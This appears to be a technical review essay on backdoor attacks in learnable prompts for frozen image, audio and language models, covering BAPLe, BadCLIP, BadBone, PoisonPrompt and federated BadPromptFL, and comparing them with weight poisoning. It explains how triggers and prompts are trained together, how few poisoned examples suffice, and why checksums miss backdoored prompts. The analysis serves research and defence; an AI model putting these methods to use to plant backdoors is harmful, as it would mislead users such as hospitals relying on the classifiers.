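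On the same X-ray datasets, the same patch succeeded two to three and a half times as often with BioMedCLIP as with MedCLIP. A fixed prompt can exploit only the change that a trigger makes to the image's vector, so BioMedCLIP's image encoder probably reacts more strongly to the patch, though nobody seems to have measured this. The low rates are also hard to interpret without a figure for the honest prompt, because a model that often confuses the classes will assign some images to the target by mistake. In the rerun by Khan and colleagues, BAPLe's own trigger succeeded on 96% of images on average, far more than any of the other three triggers, but only BAPLe's could be a universal perturbation.

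In Hanif and colleagues' TrojanWave experiments on audio, the success rate of a whistle used as the trigger ranged from 29% on a set of everyday noises to 100% on two datasets. One of these was TUT2017, which has 15 classes of acoustic scene. After they replaced the infected prompt with a retrained one, the whistle never produced the target class on TUT2017, so it was not misleading the model by itself.

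However, untrained triggers apparently have to be conspicuous. The random noise that Jindal and colleagues used with BadCLIP's generator was plainly visible. Yang and colleagues tried random noise as the trigger for SWARM, the attack with a switch token, but it failed because clean accuracy became very low once the switch was on. This is probably because faint random noise barely changes the encoder's output, so a token that forces triggered images into the target class does the same to many clean ones.

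### BadCLIP's four combinations

Bai and colleagues report an experiment that looks much like the four-way control. They took the image vector from either the clean image or the triggered one, and the target class's text vector from a prompt that the generator had made for either version. Two of the four pairings mix clean and triggered versions, which never happens in normal use because the image encoder and the generator always process the same picture. For each pairing, they plotted the distribution of cosine similarities. The similarity was highest on average when both vectors were based on the triggered image, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the attack works through the changes to both vectors together.

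The experiment supports a joint effect within BadCLIP, but it doesn't include a prompt trained without the backdoor. Even the "clean" text vectors come from the backdoored generator, when it is given a clean image. The experiment also measures similarity only for the target class. The model picks the class with the highest similarity, so whether a rise for the target changes the answer depends on the other classes. Counting the model's answers for the two mixed pairings would show how often a change in the image or text vectors alone is enough.

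The comparison with a fixed prompt is more informative. Under the same noise limit, the fixed-prompt attack worked well on seen classes but almost never on unseen ones. The noise was therefore not a universal perturbation, which should have worked on almost any image, including those from unseen classes. Noise trained alone might have done better, since in joint training the prompt produces part of the effect.

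BadCLIP's procedure includes a search for a universal perturbation. In the warm-up, training adjusts the noise while the generator keeps its random starting values, which contain no backdoor. The success rate at the end of this stage would have roughly estimated b, with an untrained prompt in place of an honest one, but the paper reports results only for the finished attack. The finished attack worked even with noise limited to a single colour step, and it would be surprising if such faint noise could mislead CLIP on its own. BadCLIP is therefore very probably a real prompt backdoor, though all the evidence for this is indirect.

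### Removing one part at a time

Researchers usually find out what each part of a method contributes by removing that part and repeating the experiment, which is called an ablation. Hanif and colleagues ran an ablation of BAPLe with PLIP on the Kather dataset, apparently for a single target class.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 0.895 | 0.828 |
| Trained noise only | 0.922 | 0.937 |
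| Patch and trained noise | 0.913 | 0.999 |

The patch is a fixed logo or text, so the first row is another case where the prompt is trained but the trigger is not. The result in the second row could come from a backdoor, a universal perturbation or both. Every row uses a prompt trained on poisoned data, so the table doesn't show how the trained noise performs with a prompt trained on clean data.

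The differences between the rows are also less certain than reporting them to three decimal places implies. In a separate test of patch size, the noise plus an 8 by 8 pixel patch succeeded on 85.1% of images, a lower rate than with the noise alone. Adding a small patch should not weaken the attack, so differences of this size may come from chance in training.

The strength of the noise matters more in BAPLe than in BadCLIP. BAPLe's patch had a success rate of 83% both on its own and with added noise of up to 2 steps. The rate rose to 87% with noise of up to 4 steps and to 99.9% at the standard limit of 8. A fixed prompt cannot react to a faint signal as BadCLIP's generator can, so the noise has to move the image vector further. This makes the vector more likely to also cross the boundary of a prompt without a backdoor.

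TrojanWave has the same gap, because Hanif and colleagues removed the waveform trigger or the spectrogram trigger but always kept the infected prompt. The only indirect evidence comes from their tests with repaired prompts, where the trained triggers still succeeded on 15.8% of recordings on average, compared with 2.3% for the whistle. This suggests that trained triggers have some effect of their own, although a repaired prompt may also retain part of the backdoor.

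There is better evidence on two other attacks with trained triggers. In Raj and Arora's object detection experiments, the patch rarely or never produced the target class on Vehicles and Mushrooms when only the text branch had trained prompts, so it evidently needed the image prompts on these datasets. On Thermal, it worked well only with prompts in both branches.

SWARM allows an even closer comparison, because the same noise can be tested on the same prompt with and without one extra token, the switch. Without the switch, the noise does little harm, but Yang and colleagues had trained the noise and the other tokens to produce this result. When they trained the noise only for use with the switch, the attack succeeded as often as before, but the noise also noticeably lowered accuracy without the switch.

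The limit on BAPLe's noise is twice that on SWARM's, and nothing in BAPLe's training discourages noise that also works with other prompts. The split between prompt and noise is therefore unknown for BAPLe's full trigger. A hospital that trained its own prompt would be safe from a backdoor, but an attacker who could alter its images could still use noise that works with a clean prompt.

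## Why few examples suffice, and the contrast with backdoors in model weights

An attacker can train a backdoored prompt on the same small set of labelled images that an honest trainer would use. In experiments by Hanif and colleagues, the BAPLe attack exceeded a 90% success rate on the Kather tissue images with 8 poisoned examples out of 288. In a separate test on the same dataset, the attack succeeded on 58.6% of triggered images when 1% of the examples (about three images) were poisoned, 95.2% when 3% were, and 99.9% when 5% were.

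### What the frozen model contributes

The model's encoders already give images of the same class similar vectors, which lie near the text vector of the class name. The attacker therefore doesn't need these few images to teach the model to recognise anything, only to shift some of the vectors relative to each other.

A simplified calculation shows why a shift learned from a few images can work on many others. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector Δ to every image's vector f, and ignore the rescaling to length 1. An image that the model would normally assign to class j gets a higher score for the target class t if

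$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot\Delta\;>\;(w_j-w_t)\cdot f$$

The right-hand side is the image's margin, which is class j's lead over the target class without the trigger. The left-hand side is the gain from the trigger, which doesn't depend on the image. Training therefore only has to make one number per competing class large enough, and every training image of that class helps. If the gain is 0.10 and the margins average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the attack works on 99.4% of images, including those the attacker never saw. Real encoders shift different images by different amounts, so the gain varies, and more training images help the attacker find noise that works on most images.

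A prompt also has few values to train, which makes it harder for the prompt to memorise the training images. BAPLe's 16 context vectors contain 8,192 values if each vector has 512 entries. The trigger noise is much larger, with 150,528 values for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, although each value can change only slightly and the same noise has to work on every image. Hanif and colleagues say that BAPLe modifies only 0.1% of the model's parameters. For a model of CLIP's size, the prompt alone would be about 0.005%, so their figure probably includes the noise, which would then account for most of the values the attacker trains.

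Fitting the trigger to the model also reduces the data needed, because training doesn't have to make the model respond to a pattern that its encoder may barely detect.

Attackers who run the training themselves can also use each image twice. In BadCLIP, Bai and colleagues train on a clean and a triggered version of every image, so the backdoor doesn't reduce the number of clean examples. For EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, they trained on 16 images from each of five classes, and these 80 images were enough for a success rate of 99.27% on the same classes. "Few-shot" describes the number of examples per class, so the total can still be large. The ImageNet training set had 8,000 images, 16 from each of 500 classes (half of ImageNet's classes).

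### How few examples are too few

Hanif and colleagues also varied the number of images per class on Kather, using the medical model PLIP.

| Images per class | Images in total | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.899 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.797 | 0.535 |
| 8 | 72 | 0.856 | 0.613 |
| 12 | 108 | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| 16 | 144 | 0.881 | 0.887 |
| 32 | 288 | 0.913 | 0.999 |

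The attack failed with two images per class and became reliable only with 12 or more. It may have failed simply because that run had no poisoned images, since a poisoning rate of 5% works out to only 0.9 of its 18 images. The run's clean accuracy is consistent with this. It was ten points higher than with four images per class, where at least one image would have been poisoned.

The success rate fell from 0.938 to 0.887 when the number of images per class rose from 12 to 16. More data should not weaken the attack, so single runs with so few images evidently vary by several points. The table therefore supports only a rough claim that around a hundred images were enough for this task.

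### Training the prompt or the whole model

If small prompts suit few-shot backdoors, training the whole model on the same images should work less well. Hanif and colleagues tested this with the three older, untrained triggers (BadNets, WaNet and FIBA), using 32 images per class for both methods. The table averages their results over the twelve pairings of model and dataset.

| Trigger | Whole model: clean accuracy | Whole model: attack success | Prompt only: clean accuracy | Prompt only: attack success |
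|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | – | 0.75 | – |
| BadNets | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| WaNet | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| FIBA | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| BAPLe | – | – | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Whole-model training gave lower success rates than BAPLe, and Hanif and colleagues suggest this is because the large network overfits the small dataset. But each of the three older triggers succeeded more often with whole-model training than with prompt-only training. BAPLe's high success rate therefore seems to come mainly from its trained trigger. Training only the prompt preserves clean accuracy better, most clearly with FIBA, where training the whole model lowered it by 11 points on average.

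Raj and Arora made a similar comparison for TrAP, their attack on object detectors, but used a trained patch. On their Vehicles dataset, they either trained prompts for the frozen detector or retrained parts of the detector.

| What they trained | Trained values | mAP on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in both branches | 0.2 million | 64.9 | 0.79 |
| Feature-mixing layers, query selector and decoder | 36 million | 67.4 | 0.74 |
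| Feature-mixing layers only | 21 million | 68.2 | 0.67 |

The prompts had 180 times fewer trained values than the largest retrained version and a slightly higher attack success rate, but the retrained detectors performed better on clean images. The medical results were the opposite, with prompts giving higher clean accuracy but lower attack success for the same trigger. The datasets, models and triggers all differ, so there is probably no general rule about which method gives the stronger backdoor. Both papers show that an attacker can create a strong backdoor without changing the model.

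The hardware is modest too. Hanif and colleagues used one RTX A6000 graphics card with 48 GB of memory, and Raj and Arora used one Tesla V100 with 32 GB. Hanif and colleagues report that BAPLe reduced GPU use by 33–35% compared with training the whole model. This saving is much smaller than the reduction in trained values, because the computer still has to run the frozen encoders and trace the error back through them to reach the prompt and the noise.

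### Poison is costly in few-shot language tasks

Earlier research on language models gives a less favourable picture of few-shot attacks. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested backdoors in models that classify sentences, for example as positive or negative reviews. The models combined RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, with a learnable prompt. Four of the five datasets had 32 training examples in two classes, and the fifth had 96 in six classes.

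Cai and colleagues first tried four existing attacks, poisoning between 2 and 10 of the 32 examples. Poisoning more examples generally made the attacks more successful but reduced clean accuracy. The two attacks with the highest success rates had a clean accuracy of around 50% on the two-class tasks, no better than guessing, and around 20% on the six-class task. The other two began with fairly high clean accuracy but lost much of it as the number of poisoned examples grew.

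One reason is that each poisoned example in these experiments replaces a clean one. With 10 of 32 poisoned, the model has only 22 correct examples to learn from, and it learns the attacker's answer from the other 10. An attacker who trains on both the clean and poisoned versions of every example, as in BadCLIP, keeps all the clean examples.

BadPrompt, an attack by Cai and colleagues, largely avoids the loss through its choice of trigger words. It takes words from texts of the target class, keeps those that a clean model associates with that class, discards any that resemble texts of other classes, and then learns which of the remaining words suit each input. With two poisoned examples, it succeeded more than 97% of the time on three of the datasets, and clean accuracy hardly fell. Without the discarding step, clean accuracy was lower in nearly every test, by up to 17 points.

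This way of choosing triggers also makes the success rate harder to interpret. If a clean model already associates certain words with the target class, adding them to a sentence might change its answer without any backdoor. Testing the same words on a clean model would help show how much of the success rate is due to the backdoor.

BadPrompt also differs from attacks on frozen models because its training objective covers the language model's parameters as well as the prompt's. The models that Cai and colleagues trained without poison were about as accurate as those in earlier studies, so the poison did cause the damage. But poison may do more damage when training can change all of a model's weights than when it can change only the prompt.

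The image experiments also show signs of a loss in clean accuracy. BAPLe's clean accuracy on Kather was 0.797 with four images per class and 0.856 with eight, compared with 0.908 for a clean prompt trained on 32. Some of this gap must be due to having fewer images, and Hanif and colleagues did not train clean prompts on four or eight for comparison. With 32 images per class, poisoning 30% of them instead of 5% lowered clean accuracy from 0.913 to 0.847. The extra poison did not help the attack, because it already succeeded almost every time. Frozen image models therefore seem to tolerate poison better than the language models did, but they still lose accuracy when enough of the training data is poisoned.

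### What the low cost leaves out

Besides a few examples, the attackers in BAPLe, BadCLIP and TrAP have a full copy of the model, including its weights, which lets them calculate how to change the noise. They also control the training, so they can train the noise together with the prompt and decide how much each kind of error counts.

An attacker who could only slip a few altered images into somebody else's training set would have neither advantage. In the medical experiments, the success of untrained triggers varied widely between models and datasets, and this attacker would not know in advance how well a trigger would work.

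The cost also excludes the model itself. Prompt attacks are cheap because somebody else has paid to train a powerful model and released it.

### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker can also put the backdoor into the model before anybody trains a prompt for it. The methods differ mainly in when the attacker gets access, which may be while the model's makers collect their data or after they have trained it.

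Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied an attacker who can only add training data. Models such as CLIP learn from image-caption pairs that their makers collect from the internet without checking each one. Carlini and Terzis put a small checkerboard patch on various images and paired them with captions that mentioned the target class. They then trained CLIP-style models from scratch on 3 million pairs, including the poisoned ones. With 300 poisoned images (0.01% of the dataset), the backdoor worked about 50% of the time when they used the models with written prompts. Clean accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

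The captions had to vary because training that brings a triggered image and its false caption closer together can move the image's vector, the caption's vector or both. Moving the caption's vector would not help this attacker, who wants the image encoder to respond to the patch. If the patch appears with many different captions, changing how the model represents the patch is easier than changing how it represents every caption. The situation is reversed in BAPLe because the image encoder is frozen.

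The backdoor also leaves a different pattern in the image vectors. In one of the poisoned models, two unrelated clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, whereas two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes this as a change in the geometry of the representation, not only in the boundaries between classes. BAPLe's fixed prompt can change only the boundaries.

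A larger dataset gave little protection. With 300 poisoned images, the attack was about equally effective whether the dataset contained 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it weakened only when the dataset grew beyond a million pairs. The number of poisoned images mattered more than their share of the dataset. Larger models were also easier to attack. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million, and worked consistently with 30 million. Carlini and Terzis did not test models or datasets as large as the original CLIP's, so applying either trend to CLIP is an extrapolation.

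Training one of these models took about 100 GPU-hours, far more than training a prompt would, but in a real attack the model's makers would do that training. The attacker only has to publish a few hundred images where the makers are likely to collect them. Poisoning the pre-training data could therefore require even less computing from the attacker than a prompt backdoor. But the attacker can't check whether the images reached the training set or whether the backdoor works. Bai and colleagues point out that the success rate stayed below 80% even with 1,500 poisoned images.

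*BadEncoder* (2021) presents an attack on an image encoder that is already trained. The attacker continues the encoder's training so that triggered images get vectors similar to those of the target class, then passes the altered encoder on. Users build classifiers on it, and classifiers for several tasks inherit the backdoor at once. The researchers demonstrated this on CLIP's image encoder and on an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet.

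The other BadCLIP attack, by Liang and colleagues, also changes CLIP's weights. Bai and colleagues classify it as training-data poisoning, while Raj and Arora list it under malicious fine-tuning. The two descriptions are compatible, since an attacker can download the finished model and continue training it on poisoned data.

Bai and colleagues compared their prompt attack with a simple version of this approach, which fine-tunes a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on poisoned data. Fine-tuning gave a success rate of 94.60% and a clean accuracy of 58.40%, compared with 98.75% and 67.10% for the prompt attack. Some of the difference in clean accuracy arises because a learned prompt also adapts the model to the task, rather than from damage caused by fine-tuning.

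### The comparison on STL10

Bai and colleagues also compared their attack with BadEncoder on STL10, a dataset of ten classes of everyday objects and animals. Both attacks used a ResNet-50 image encoder, 16 labelled images per class and "truck" as the target class. BadEncoder needs additional images, which can be unlabelled, to alter the encoder. Bai and colleagues varied the number and source of these additional images.

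| Attack | Additional images | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 50,000 from STL10 | 94.83 | 99.96 |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 from STL10 | 94.74 | 92.47 |
| BadEncoder | 1,000 from STL10 | 94.01 | 17.39 |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 from SVHN (house numbers) | 91.33 | 11.45 |
| BadCLIP (prompt attack) | none | 95.13 | 98.57 |

BadEncoder was slightly more successful than the prompt attack when it had 50,000 additional images, but with 1,000 it barely worked, succeeding only 17.39% of the time. If the test included trucks, even a model that ignored the trigger would score about 10%. The source of the images also mattered, since 5,000 pictures of house numbers were less useful than 1,000 images from STL10.

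BadEncoder probably needs so much data because it changes an entire encoder. The attacker wants the embeddings of triggered images to move towards the target class and those of all other images to stay where they are. A thousand images cover only a small part of what the encoder can represent, and training can adjust its millions of weights to meet the objective on those images without meeting it on others. A prompt attack leaves the encoder's response to clean images intact from the start.

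"None" in the table means no images beyond the 160 labelled ones, which both attacks used. In BadEncoder, the labelled images belong to the user, who trains a classifier on them after receiving the altered encoder, and the attacker has no part in that training. In the prompt attack, the attacker uses the labelled images to train the prompt and the trigger together. BadEncoder's attacker therefore has the harder task, so the comparison doesn't show that prompt attacks would need less data under the same conditions.

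The additional data matter more for some subjects than for others. Anyone can download 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and they don't need labels. Medical images are harder to get because there are fewer of them and privacy rules protect them. Hanif and colleagues give this as the reason older attacks threaten medical models less.

### How the two kinds differ for users and inspectors

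| | Prompt backdoor | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | A copy of the frozen model and control over the prompt's training | A way to add data to the model's training, or the ability to alter the model and pass it on |
| Data | Labelled examples of a task: 80 images for BadCLIP on EuroSAT, 288 for BAPLe on Kather | 300 poisoned images among 3 million for about 50% success (Carlini and Terzis), or thousands of additional unlabelled images (BadEncoder) |
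| Reach across tasks | People who use that prompt, if the target class is among their possible answers | Potentially many tasks, including those of people who train their own prompts or classifiers |
| If the user replaces the prompt | The backdoor is gone, though a trained trigger may still have some effect | The backdoor can remain |
| Where an inspector must look | The prompt, or the network that generates it | The model's weights, their origin and the training data |

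*BadCLIP* and *BadEncoder* describe different kinds of generalisation. In *BadCLIP*, Bai and colleagues say that prompt backdoors can generalise but backdoors from fine-tuning the image encoder cannot, whereas *BadEncoder* reports that one altered encoder affects several tasks. BadCLIP's prompt generator can accept new class names immediately. A classifier built on BadEncoder's encoder has a fixed list of classes, so the user has to train another to recognise new classes. If the user trains it on the same altered encoder, it can inherit the backdoor too. By contrast, a user who discards a BadCLIP prompt and trains a new one gets rid of the backdoor.

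However, a weight backdoor doesn't automatically affect every use of the model. Carlini and Terzis found that a poisoned model could be vulnerable when used with written prompts even when a classifier trained on its image vectors was not. They could not explain the difference.

### A weight backdoor that needs a prompt

*BadBone*, by Ziqing Yang and colleagues, describes a backdoor that doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. It is in the model's weights, but it is meant to work only when the user has added a learned prompt and the input contains the trigger. The attacker never sees the prompt, which the user trains honestly on clean data.

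The prompts are frames of trained pixels around the image, like those in *BadVisualPrompt*, and the models are ordinary image classifiers trained on ImageNet. To prepare a model for a prompt that doesn't exist yet, the attacker imitates the user. The method alternates between two steps, where φ stands for the values of the prompt and θ for the weights of the model:

$$\text{prompt step:}\quad \min_{\phi}\ L\big(F_{\theta,\phi}(x),\,y\big)$$

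$$\text{weight step:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \gamma\,\ell_{\text{trigger}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{ImageNet}}$$

The attacker first freezes the model and trains a prompt on data similar to the user's, then freezes that prompt and changes the model's weights. Three losses in this second step train the model to give the target class for triggered images, to classify clean images from the user's task correctly, and to remain accurate on ImageNet. The attacker then discards the prompt and distributes only the model.

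Yang's team tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 model. After the team, acting as the user, trained a new prompt on separate data, the attack succeeded on 98.66% of triggered images. With a clean model and an honest prompt, the same trigger produced the target class for only 12.44% of images, so the trigger does little by itself. With the smaller ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 97.28% of the time when the user's prompt was a patch on the image instead of a frame. Replacing the prompt therefore doesn't remove this backdoor, even if the new prompt has a different shape.

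The user might also be pleased with how the altered ResNet-50 performs on their task. With a learned prompt, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for the clean model, because the weight step had also trained it on the user's task. But its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.15% to 72.03%, which a user could notice by checking the published figure for the original model.

To show that the backdoor is inactive without a prompt, the researchers removed the prompt and added the trigger to ImageNet images. The altered models assigned about 0.10% of these images to the target class, the same as clean models and the share expected for one of 1,000 classes. But the test changed the images as well as removing the prompt, so it doesn't show which change kept the backdoor inactive. Testing triggered CIFAR-10 images without a prompt would have been more direct.

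In the same test, the clean and altered ResNet-50 models both misclassified 24.16% of the triggered ImageNet pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The altered model is 72.03% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so it gets about 28% of them wrong, and the trigger would have to make it more accurate. One of the figures may be a mistake. There is much stronger evidence that the attack survives a change of prompt than that it needs a prompt to work.

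This attack takes more computing time than training a backdoored prompt. On an A100 graphics card, one pass of prompt training took about 30 seconds. One pass of weight training took about 32 minutes, partly because it also used 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The whole attack took about 11.5 hours with the smaller ResNet-18, most of it spent on weight training. But the attack can work with fairly few images of the user's task. Its success rate was 98.60% with 1,000 triggered images and 1,000 clean ones.

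The attacker also has to guess the user's task reasonably well. When the researchers prepared the model with STL-10 images and the user's task was CIFAR-10, which has similar classes, the attack succeeded 97.64% of the time. When they used photographs of faces instead, the success rate was still 79.26%, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 11.50%, too low for any user to keep the model. The attack also assumes that the user follows the provider's instructions on which of the model's 1,000 outputs represents each class of the new task. The researchers expect the method to work on CLIP's image encoder with a different clean loss, but left that for future work.

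BadBone complicates the test described earlier, which compares an honest and an infected prompt on inputs with and without the trigger. On a model altered this way, an honest prompt would also give the target class for nearly all triggered images. An inspector who assumed the model was genuine would conclude that the trigger was a universal perturbation and that there was no backdoor. To find the real cause, the inspector would have to repeat the test on a trusted copy of the model, where the success rate would fall to around 12%. A trusted copy may not exist if the attacker is the company that made the model.

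## Prompts supplied by others

The attacker in *BadBone* has to supply the model. An attacker who puts the backdoor in a prompt can leave the model unchanged, but needs a user who accepts a prompt from someone else. Researchers usually assume this happens through prompt-as-a-service, in which a third party trains a learnable prompt and the user runs it with a frozen model. How much prompt backdoors matter in practice depends largely on whether people get prompts this way.

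### Where the idea comes from

Training a good prompt takes effort, so a user without the expertise could send labelled images to a specialist, who would return a finished prompt. Huang and colleagues described this service in 2023 for prompts made of pixels and called it promising.

In *PoisonPrompt*, Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) consider a different customer, the company that runs a language model. Prompt engineers train prompts for the model and license them to the company. As evidence that people have explored this idea, they cite *PromptCARE*, their own earlier paper on protecting prompts against copying. They also write that engineers and users already trade prompts, citing the online marketplace PromptBase. But PromptBase sells written prompts, which a buyer can read.

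Two years later, Hanif and colleagues wrote in *TrojanWave* that prompt-as-a-service "has emerged" as a way to adapt audio models, and referred to its "increasing use". Their sources for the idea are OpenPrompt, a software toolkit for people who want to train their own prompts, and a study of the privacy risks of visual prompts. Neither is a survey of services or their customers, and the paper cites nothing for the increase. Descriptions of prompt-as-a-service have become more confident since 2023 without a matching increase in evidence.

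### Three ways to obtain a prompt

A user can commission a prompt, download a finished one, or train one jointly with other organisations. The table shows what each party holds and what the user can check.

| | Trained to order | Downloaded | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The user sends them to the provider | The publisher's own | Each participant keeps its own |
| Frozen model | Provider and user each have a copy | Publisher and user each have a copy | Every participant has a copy |
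| Who trains the prompt | The provider | The publisher | All participants, while a server averages their results |
| What the user can check | Accuracy on examples held back from the provider | The publisher's identity, and accuracy if the user has labelled examples | Accuracy of the shared prompt on the user's own data |
| Who can plant a backdoor | The provider | The publisher, or anyone who can replace the file | Any participant |
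| How the trigger arrives | In an input to the user's system | In an input to the system of anyone who uses the prompt | In an input to any participant's system |

A provider who trains a prompt to order has the most control. In Huang and colleagues' scenario, the provider knows the user's task in detail, has some of the user's data and decides the shape and position of the prompt. They also point out that methods for finding poisoned examples in a dataset don't help here. The provider poisons the data after receiving it and sends back only the prompt, so the user never sees the poisoned set.

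Hanif and colleagues list privacy among the advantages of prompt-as-a-service, because users can run the prompt on private data themselves. This advantage applies to the data they classify, but not to the training examples if the provider needs those to make the prompt.

A user who downloads a prompt may have no labelled data. Khan and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes backdoored medical prompts on a public repository such as Hugging Face, where hospitals could download them for their own models. The attacker doesn't know who will use the prompts, so the attack works only if the target class is among the user's possible answers.

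Somebody still has to put the trigger into an input, however the user obtained the prompt. Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker can do this. The assumption is mild for a system that accepts files from the public, such as one that screens uploaded photographs, because the attacker can use it like any other customer. It is much stronger for an X-ray that goes straight from the scanner to the hospital's classifier, because the attacker would need access to the image on the way to add faint noise to the file itself. The supplier doesn't have to be the one who submits the trigger, and could sell it to people who want to get past the system.

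### A prompt bought for a language model

*PoisonPrompt* considers a company that runs a language model with a prompt it has bought. The trigger is a few words in a customer's query, so it reaches the model more directly than in the other scenarios, and anyone who can send a query can activate the backdoor.

Yao and colleagues used models that classify a text by filling in a blank. For example, the model reads a film review followed by the prompt and a blank, and the word it fills in gives the review's class. They froze three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA), whereas in the earlier BadPrompt experiments the training objective also covered the model's own parameters. They poisoned 5% of the training examples and alternated between two steps. One step updates the prompt on clean and poisoned examples. The other searches the vocabulary for better trigger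 words. It calculates which words should raise the probability of the attacker's answer, tests this shortlist, and keeps the word that works best.

Across six datasets, models using backdoored prompts made of trained vectors gave the attacker's answer for at least 97% of texts containing the trigger. Yao and colleagues also put backdoors in prompts made of four words, chosen by a method called AutoPrompt, and these succeeded at least 90% of the time. A prompt that a person can read may therefore still be unsafe, since an automatic search may choose words that reveal nothing about their effect. The backdoor lowered accuracy by less than 10% in every case, and by less for trained vectors than for words.

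The success rates need two qualifications. First, the attack chooses target words to which the model already assigns a high probability in the blank, excluding any that stand for a real answer. This makes the backdoor easier to train, but a system that only compares the scores of the permitted answers would never output such a word. Second, Yao and colleagues report no test of the trigger words with a clean prompt. They fitted these words to the frozen model, so some of the effect could come from the words alone, as with trained noise in images.

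### Why a supplied prompt widens the threat

An attacker can make a backdoored prompt using a private copy of the public model, without access to the victim's copy. Putting a backdoor in the model's weights, by contrast, requires changing the weights that the victim will use.

The usual check on a downloaded model fails for the same reason. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. If the user's code matches the one the maker published, the weights are genuine. A prompt attack leaves the weights unchanged, so the check passes. A checksum for the prompt would show whether somebody had replaced the file since its publication, but if the publisher added the backdoor, the published code would match the backdoored file.

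Prompts also have more potential suppliers than models do. Few organisations can train a model like CLIP, so a careful user can stick to models from a handful of well-known makers. But almost anyone can train a prompt for such a model. Khan and colleagues ran all the BAPLe++ experiments on a single RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A user who wants prompts for many specialised tasks may have to rely on suppliers with no reputation to lose.

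A single backdoored prompt can affect many users. Every unmodified copy of a model has the same weights, so the same trigger activates the backdoor for everyone who uses the prompt with that model. This applies most directly to downloaded prompts, since a provider who trains prompts to order would have to plant a backdoor in each customer's prompt separately.

A backdoored prompt poses this risk even if it works only in the model it was trained for. If it also worked in other models, there would be more possible victims.

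### Whether a backdoor survives a change of model

Khan and colleagues took prompts and triggers that they had trained on one medical model and used them, unchanged, in another. They compared the result with an attack trained directly on the second model, using two measures:

$$\text{CAD}=A(P_{\text{own}})-A(P_{\text{moved}})$$

$$\text{BAD}=S(P_{\text{own}},\delta_{\text{own}})-S(P_{\text{moved}},\delta_{\text{moved}})$$

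All four values on the right are measured on the second model. A is clean accuracy and S is the attack success rate. P_own and δ_own are a prompt and a trigger trained on that model, while P_moved and δ_moved were trained on the first. CAD, the clean accuracy difference, is the accuracy the user loses by loading the moved prompt instead of the model's own. BAD, the backdoor accuracy difference, is the corresponding drop in attack success rate when the prompt and trigger are both moved. If the model's own attack succeeds on 99% of images and the moved one on 92%, BAD is 0.07. A BAD near zero means the attack transfers well.

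For chest X-rays, how well the attack transfers depends strongly on the direction. From MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, BAD was below 0.1. Attacks trained directly on BioMedCLIP succeeded almost every time, so the transferred attacks must have succeeded on roughly 90% of images or more. The attack weakened considerably when transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, the two tissue models, transfer was about equally good in both directions but varied with the dataset. It was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, where BAD was close to zero.

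These results only partly support the claim that a backdoor can spread between models. The DigestPath result came with a substantial loss of clean accuracy. A hospital that saw accuracy fall after loading a foreign prompt would probably not keep it, so the attack would fail in practice even if the backdoor transferred. The loss also makes the success rate harder to interpret, because a moved prompt that favoured the target class even on clean images would produce the same clean accuracy and success rate.

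Khan and colleagues also transferred the prompt and the trigger together. They did not test the transferred trigger with a clean prompt trained on the second model, so the attack's success there could come from the prompt, the trigger or both. Attacks trained on MedCLIP may work so well on BioMedCLIP because BioMedCLIP is sensitive even to untrained patches, as the BAPLe experiments suggested.

For a backdoor to transfer between models, a user must also have some reason to load the prompt into a model it wasn't made for. The more serious case is the ordinary one, in which many people use one prompt with the same public model and no transfer is needed.

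### Prompts that many parties train together

Federated learning lets several organisations train one system without pooling their data. To train a learnable prompt, a central server sends the current version to all participants, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the result. The server averages the returned prompts and sends out the average to start the next round. Hospitals that are not allowed to share patients' images could still train a common prompt this way.

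Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BadPromptFL*, showed that a few malicious clients can put a backdoor in the shared prompt. Each malicious client trains its copy of the prompt and a noise trigger to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where λ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and the attack. It returns the prompt to the server like everybody else but keeps the trigger back. The malicious clients exchange their triggers in private and average them after each round, so that they all train towards the same backdoor.

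One might expect the honest majority to dilute the attack until nothing was left. A simplified calculation shows why this need not happen. Let g be the distance between the shared prompt and a backdoored one, and suppose that moving along this line has no effect on clean images. Honest clients then have no reason to move the prompt in either direction. If a share ρ of the clients is malicious, and each of them covers a fraction a of the remaining distance, the distance after averaging is

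$$(1-\rho)\,g+\rho\,(1-a)\,g=(1-\rho a)\,g$$

With ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the shared prompt covers only 10% of the distance in one round. But honest clients start the next round from the average, so they keep what the attackers have gained. The prompt has covered 65% of the distance after 10 rounds and 88% after 20. In practice, a backdoor affects clean images somewhat, and honest training will partly undo it. Even so, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate became high within the first 10 to 20 of 100 rounds.

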